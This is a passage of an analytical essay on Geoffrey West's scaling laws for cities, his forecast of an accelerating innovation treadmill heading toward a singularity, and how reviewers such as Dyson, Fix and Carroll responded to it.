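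Some economic models of innovation predict acceleration for a different reason from West's. In these models, every new idea can combine with all the old ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* contrasts them with a century of remarkably consistent growth in GDP per head. The economist Martin Weitzman explains the steady growth by arguing that innovation needs more than ideas.

Innovation does seem to need more and more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *What do you do with an idea*, from the investor's newsletter Not Boring, accepts that the pattern appears in various fields but doubts that a shortage of ideas explains it. The more important limitation for the treadmill is that chip density measures output within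 one technology. Returns that fall before a reset and recover after it would be compatible with West's cycles.

In 2023, Michael Park and colleagues came closer to measuring resets. They scored papers and patents as disruptive if later work cited them without citing their predecessors, and found that disruptiveness had declined steeply since 1945. Other researchers attribute much of the decline to missing data, because a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score. The average over millions of papers could also fall while the few that matter for a reset became more frequent.

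In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) separate the two kinds of advance. They collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1, and counted an attempt as a record if it beat the previous best. As attempts accumulate, each new one is less likely to set a record, but the chance falls more slowly than it would if every attempt were a random draw from the same pool. Records also come in bursts, and the longer a field has gone without one, the longer the next is likely to take.

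Their model reproduces this by combining refinements, which improve one component of the best existing solution, with radical attempts, which start again from nothing. (They call radical attempts "radical resets", but these are far smaller than West's resets.) Refinements supply most of the records. The number of records from radical attempts grows only as the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each further record takes about 2.7 times as many total attempts as the one before.

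Yin and Wang count attempts rather than years, so the pace in years depends on how often people make attempts. If the total number of attempts grows exponentially, radical records arrive at a steady rate. The intervals between them would shrink only if attempts grew faster than exponentially. If West's resets followed the same rule, exponential growth in research effort would not produce an accelerating treadmill.

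### Signs of quickening

Inventors have become quicker to use new opportunities. An analysis quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily compares the year each invention on a list of major inventions appeared with an estimate of when it first became feasible. Of the 30 inventions that appeared more than a century after becoming feasible, 29 date from before 1900. Of all the inventions on the list made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming feasible. However, the list stops at 1970, and a shorter delay doesn't mean that major opportunities arise more often.

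People also adopt new technologies faster than they did in the nineteenth century. Telephones took about seventy years to reach half of American homes, while smartphones reached half of American adults within about six years of the first iPhone. But television spread about as fast as smartphones, from under a tenth of American homes in 1950 to almost nine-tenths in 1960, so much of the speed-up had happened by the 1950s. Faster adoption would let a reset take effect sooner, which the treadmill requires, but it doesn't make the next reset arrive sooner.

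The most dramatic recent acceleration is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. This is a jump in one field's output, not yet a change in the conditions for growth across whole economies. If the AI systems behind it turn out to be a reset, dated to the mid-2020s, it would come about thirty years after Modis's 1995 milestone. That gap would be shorter than the previous one of 45 years, but about twice as long as the exponential curve predicted.

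## Where West says acceleration leads, and how reviewers answered

West doesn't expect any economy to reach the singularity. In the last part of *Scale*, he says that growth must restart on new terms or slow down before then, or the economy will collapse. In 2020, on the podcast episode *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, he said he had left the book's ending open partly because he had no answer.

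The warning resembles that of Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply. Critics replied that Malthus had forgotten innovation, and critics of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* made the same reply in the twentieth century. West thinks the critics were right that innovation prevents collapse, but he argues that each innovation delays it for less time than the last.

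### A timetable

West gave New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2017), a rough timetable in which the next innovation as big as information technology had to come within 20 years and the one after that perhaps 15 years later. If each interval were three-quarters as long as the one before, the series would last 80 years and end in 2097. In the podcast, West imagined a society that needs something like the internet every eight months, then every six, and called the idea "nuts". Those intervals shrink by the same ratio, and on the 2017 timetable society would reach them in about 2094.

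These numbers are illustrations and don't follow from the scaling of cities. With β at 1.15 and the other terms of growth unchanged, population would have to grow almost sevenfold to cut an interval from 20 years to 15. In the podcast, West gave dates for the steps from mainframes to laptops, then admitted that he was making them up. He also recalled that John Maynard Keynes had expected technology to shrink the working week to about 20 hours, and took the mistake as a lesson in how dangerous such speculation is.

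### Whether people can keep up

West suspects that people will reach their limit before the innovations run out. He says that when he was young, people expected life to be much the same fifty years later, whereas a person now lives through at least one major shift and probably two. He compares humanity to Sisyphus, condemned to roll a rock up a mountain for ever, except that our rock gets bigger, the mountain gets higher and we have to climb faster each time. On another podcast, The Great Simplification, he called the eventual result a "socioeconomic heart attack".

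The business writer Peter Hinssen (2026), in *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies*, asked West how long brains that haven't changed in 10,000 years can keep adapting. West answered that many signs suggest we are at or near the point where we can't keep adapting.

This claim is hard to assess. The same brains got through the industrial revolution, so we can't infer the limit from their age, and neither man offers a measure of adaptation that could show we are approaching it. West's own evidence points slightly the other way. In a 2024 lecture at Johns Hopkins University, he showed that people adopt new technologies faster and faster, which one wouldn't expect of a society near the limit of its ability to adapt. People can use a technology without coping well with its effects on work or politics, so West could still be right about our ability to cope, but he would need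 different data to show it.

### The remedy

In the book, West proposes a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo to develop what he calls a grand unified theory of sustainability. He doesn't describe the society that would result or say which term of the growth equation would change.

In a later interview on The Great Simplification, West said that clean energy wouldn't be enough. Counting cars, buildings, factories and everything else, an American uses about 11,000 watts, which is a hundred times what a resting body needs and roughly what a dozen elephants use. The sun could supply that much for everyone, but clean power wouldn't remove the social feedback that drives superlinear growth and quickens the pace of life. The physicist Sean Carroll (2024) points out that many countries have cut their greenhouse gas emissions while their economies grew. That is good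 news about the climate, but it doesn't answer West, because the collapse he warns of could happen in an economy with no emissions.

West thinks the way people deal with one another has to change. He says he was despondent about the treadmill until he noticed he had been confusing innovation with technology. An innovation can also be cultural (his example is Marxism), so the next reset might be a society that stays inventive and comfortable without growing. He says nobody knows whether such a society is possible.

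Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, asked whether new institutions could push the exponent for cities below 1. West said he had thought about this a lot without much success. An exponent below 1 would stop the treadmill, because growth would level off as it does in animals. But people in larger cities would each produce less than people in smaller ones, which would remove much of the reason for having large cities.

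West's steady society would also be hard to maintain if cities kept the exponent of 1.15 and simply stopped growing. Each city would have to stay exactly at the threshold between growth and decline, where any small gain or loss of people leads to further gains or losses. An animal settles at its adult size on its own, but a superlinear city would have to keep correcting its consumption to stay the same size, and West hasn't said who would manage this.

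The nearest West comes to a solution is a hope for leadership. He argues that Donald Trump changed American public life in less than a year, though most social scientists would have said that this would take decades. A leader with the same charisma and the opposite message, such as a Gandhi or a Mandela, might therefore persuade people to accept limited growth just as quickly. The podcaster Joshua Spodek, in *Geoffrey West, part 3*, remarks how rarely scientists say that their research points to leadership. West calls the idea a fantasy and doesn't present it as science. Carroll's view of social change suggests that such a leader would have to change the rules as well as persuade people, because individuals mostly pursue their own interests within the rules they face, and values matter on a large scale only once they become laws, taxes, institutions or some other shared constraint.

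### A singularity that doesn't need AI

In his 2018 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson paired West's singularity with Kurzweil's. He described the singularity as a world crisis driven by the explosive growth of AI. He said that most people regard it as science fiction, but that West takes it seriously as a consequence of scaling laws.

The two ideas share the accelerating curve, and neither man expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil writes in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* that his Singularity does not reach infinite levels of computation or memory. In the version that Vinge and Kurzweil made popular, the acceleration comes from a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. West's feedback comes from people meeting in cities, so his equation would give a singularity even in a world without computers. Kurzweil expects civilisation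 to come through the change transformed, while West expects it to break down unless a reset comes first. In West's scheme, powerful AI would be one more candidate for a reset, though the example he gave in 2020 was driverless cars.

So Dyson was wrong about the mechanism, though West has since moved closer to the people Dyson grouped him with. According to Carroll, who heard the Johns Hopkins lecture, West discussed the technological singularity by name and traced it to an offhand remark by von Neumann, for which he sees his own work as supplying the mathematics. Even then, he said little about AI. He based his case on the increasingly rapid adoption of technology and on data that the climate scientist Will Steffen and colleagues had collected on the "Great Acceleration", the surge since about 1950 in 24 measures of human activity and its effects on the planet.

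West told The Great Simplification that this data had revived his work on the subject. He has written equations for the "anthroposphere", by which he means all the world's social and economic activity taken as one system, and he says they agree beautifully with the curves. He calls the results "postdictions"; the data existed before the equations did. Nearly all such curves shoot upwards, and Carroll warns that limited, noisy data can make it very difficult to tell a curve heading for a singularity from an ordinary exponential. At the time of the lecture, West hadn't published much of the theory. Its first serious test will be whether it predicts data from years he hadn't seen when he wrote it.

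### An elite, a collapse or a shrinking population

West is more pessimistic in his interview with Hinssen than in the book. Hinssen quoted Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, as saying that anyone outside the top 0.1% will be a peasant, and West replied that this was exactly his concern. He fears that a small elite will control everything while everyone else loses agency, or that society will collapse into a fragmented, chaotic world. He wonders whether the present turn to authoritarian politics is an early sign. It might be, but the 1930s saw a much worse turn when the pace of life was slower, so the present one is weak evidence that acceleration is the cause.

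Hinssen brought up AI in the interview, describing a thirty-person company that runs 270 AI agents and can outperform a firm with ten times the staff. West talked instead about depopulation, which he thinks may matter more than any other change. He said the modern economy developed on the assumption that the population would keep growing, and that nobody has a model of what happens when the market shrinks.

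West's own equation, though only a partial model, has an implication he doesn't mention. If a city loses half its people and β is 1.15, output per head falls by 10%, while the critical time in the simplified formula gets 11% longer. Residents become somewhat poorer and the treadmill slows down. The largest cities may keep growing for decades while the world's population falls, because people will go on moving to them. Even so, population is what multiplies in West's original equation, and depopulation removes that growth. If he thinks depopulation will dwarf everything else, he has less reason to expect a singularity, and he would have to base the forecast on wealth or energy use instead.

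West told Hinssen that part of him is an optimist who thinks people will muddle through, but that as a scientist he sees a singularity coming in the global data.

### What the reviewers made of it

Few reviewers tested the forecast. Ouellette repeated West's account of the treadmill and his prediction of another major shift, and judged that he had built a "rigorous and convincing case" for his thesis. Banavar, who was very critical of the fractal networks, repeated the singularity prediction in *An intriguing take on complexity* and called the paper by Johansen and Sornette groundbreaking. Blair Fix gave the most detailed criticism of West's data in *A Review of Geoffrey West's 'Scale'*, published on Economics from the Top Down, but didn't discuss the forecast.

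One of Fix's objections still damages West's argument. West reads the higher wages of large cities as higher productivity. Fix answers that wages measure income, and that cities may have high incomes partly because they have the power to draw in resources from elsewhere. Rural people also do more for one another without payment (Fix's mother cut his hair until he left for the city at 18), which lowers their recorded income but not what they produce. If a good part of the urban wage premium is a transfer from other places, the world as a whole can't grow superlinearly by building bigger cities.

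West's best reply is that some superlinear quantities are plainly not transfers. Dyson cites one from the book: the number of telephone conversations in a city scales with the 1.15 power of its population in both Britain and Portugal. This supports the claim that people in big cities have more contact. It doesn't show that the extra contact produces the extra income, which is what the growth equation needs, so Fix's point stands for wages. (He has a similar complaint about patents, which in his view measure the fencing-off of new ideas rather than their number.)

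Dyson's main complaint was that West has laws but no theory. Kepler found regularities in the planets' motion, and Newton explained them 59 years later. Dyson wrote that the Santa Fe group can play Kepler but doesn't come close to Newton. He wanted a theory of complexity to explain, for example, why there are ten thousand species of birds and only five thousand of mammals, and why human societies fight so often.

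That is a lot to ask, and the treadmill doesn't depend on counting birds. Bettencourt had also derived an exponent for cities from how people move and meet, so there is more theory than Dyson acknowledged. But the complaint is fair about innovation. Nothing in the growth equation produces a reset or determines its effects. West has a theory of why continued growth requires innovation, but he only gives examples of how the resets happened, from the discovery of oil to the computer.

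Several reviewers distrusted the ambition. The reviewer in NYU's *Scale* worried about "the Single Answer to Everything" and recalled the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that human needs and goals don't fit into one scheme. Advisor Perspectives' *The Rules of Growth* (2017) objected to the Apollo-style programme and suspected West of "talking his book", or recommending what would benefit him. His motives don't settle whether the programme is a good idea. A better objection is that West hasn't said how anyone would recognise a finished theory of sustainability, whereas Apollo's engineers knew what success would look like.

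Dyson went further than the other reviewers, comparing West's theory to Marx's, which he called the last grand unified theory meant to make human existence sustainable. Marx's theory changed behaviour over large parts of the world, he wrote, but the changes didn't last. Dyson expected West's theory to run into similar trouble because it would set the rules everyone had to live by.

West's comments on cities count against this reading. He says he is very reluctant to tell city governments what to do, and he regards planned cities such as Brasília and Canberra as failures that became liveable only as their residents reshaped them. He describes the unified theory as a mathematical framework for a conversation that everybody can join. But Dyson's worry has some basis, because in the same interview West said that in his darkest moments he sees much to be said for benevolent dictatorship, though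 he then called himself a committed and naive democrat. And if a society without growth does need permanent management, it is still unclear who would set the rules, even if West would rather not do it himself.

### Small societies

Dyson's alternative was freedom, with new ideas coming from small societies. He based this on genetic drift, the random change in a population's genes from one generation to the next, which is ten times faster among ten thousand people than among a million. He argued that if ten million people are divided into a thousand isolated villages, one village may by luck become exceptionally able and produce a burst of genius. His examples include Athens around 500 BC, Venice around 1300 and Manchester around 1750.

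Genetic drift is too weak to support Dyson's theory. By the standard formula, even after a thousand years of complete isolation, the luckiest of those villages would be ahead of the average by at most about a fifth of the standard deviation between individuals. His examples were not isolated villages either. Venice in 1300 was one of the largest cities in Europe and lived by trade, so it fits West's theory at least as well as Dyson's.

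Small societies would still slow the treadmill, but West told Hagens that splitting New York into a hundred cities the size of Santa Fe would mean more energy use, more pollution and fewer ideas. With exponents of 1.15 and 0.85, the hundred cities would together produce half as much as New York and need twice the infrastructure. In return, the simplified critical time would double. Someone who values freedom as Dyson did might accept those losses.

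Dyson also faulted West for assuming that humanity will stay on one planet. More room would postpone a shortage of resources but wouldn't remove the feedback that leads to a singularity. Colonies too far apart to work together would remove that feedback, since each would grow as a separate small society. But Dyson guessed that cheap space travel was two hundred years away, and the intervals West gave RNZ run out in eighty.

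### A change of phase

Carroll took the forecast more seriously than any of the book's reviewers. He had never worried about the technological singularity, because he thought Kurzweil's counts of breakthroughs depended too much on what one chose to count. The adoption data in the 2024 lecture seemed more objective to him. He concluded that if one takes the numbers seriously, a different way of living will arrive in the next fifty to a hundred years.

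Carroll disagrees with West about what happens at the singularity. West argued that society can avoid it by continuing to innovate. To show that singularities occur in ordinary physics, he used a graph of propane's heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm it by one degree, which rises towards infinity at a particular temperature. At that temperature the propane changes phase, as ice does when it melts, and settles into a new equilibrium. Carroll thinks society may also go through its singularity and settle into a new state, which could be better or worse. He says that he doesn't claim to understand West's underlying theory, and that there may be no transition coming at all.

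The comparison with propane is suggestive but loose. Physicists know that propane settles because they can measure it before and after the transition, but nobody can do that for an economy. The growth equation has no meaningful solution after the critical time, so it can't be used to predict whether a stable state follows. The best evidence for Carroll's reading is the long slowdown in world population growth, which has so far brought neither a collapse nor a new cycle of acceleration.
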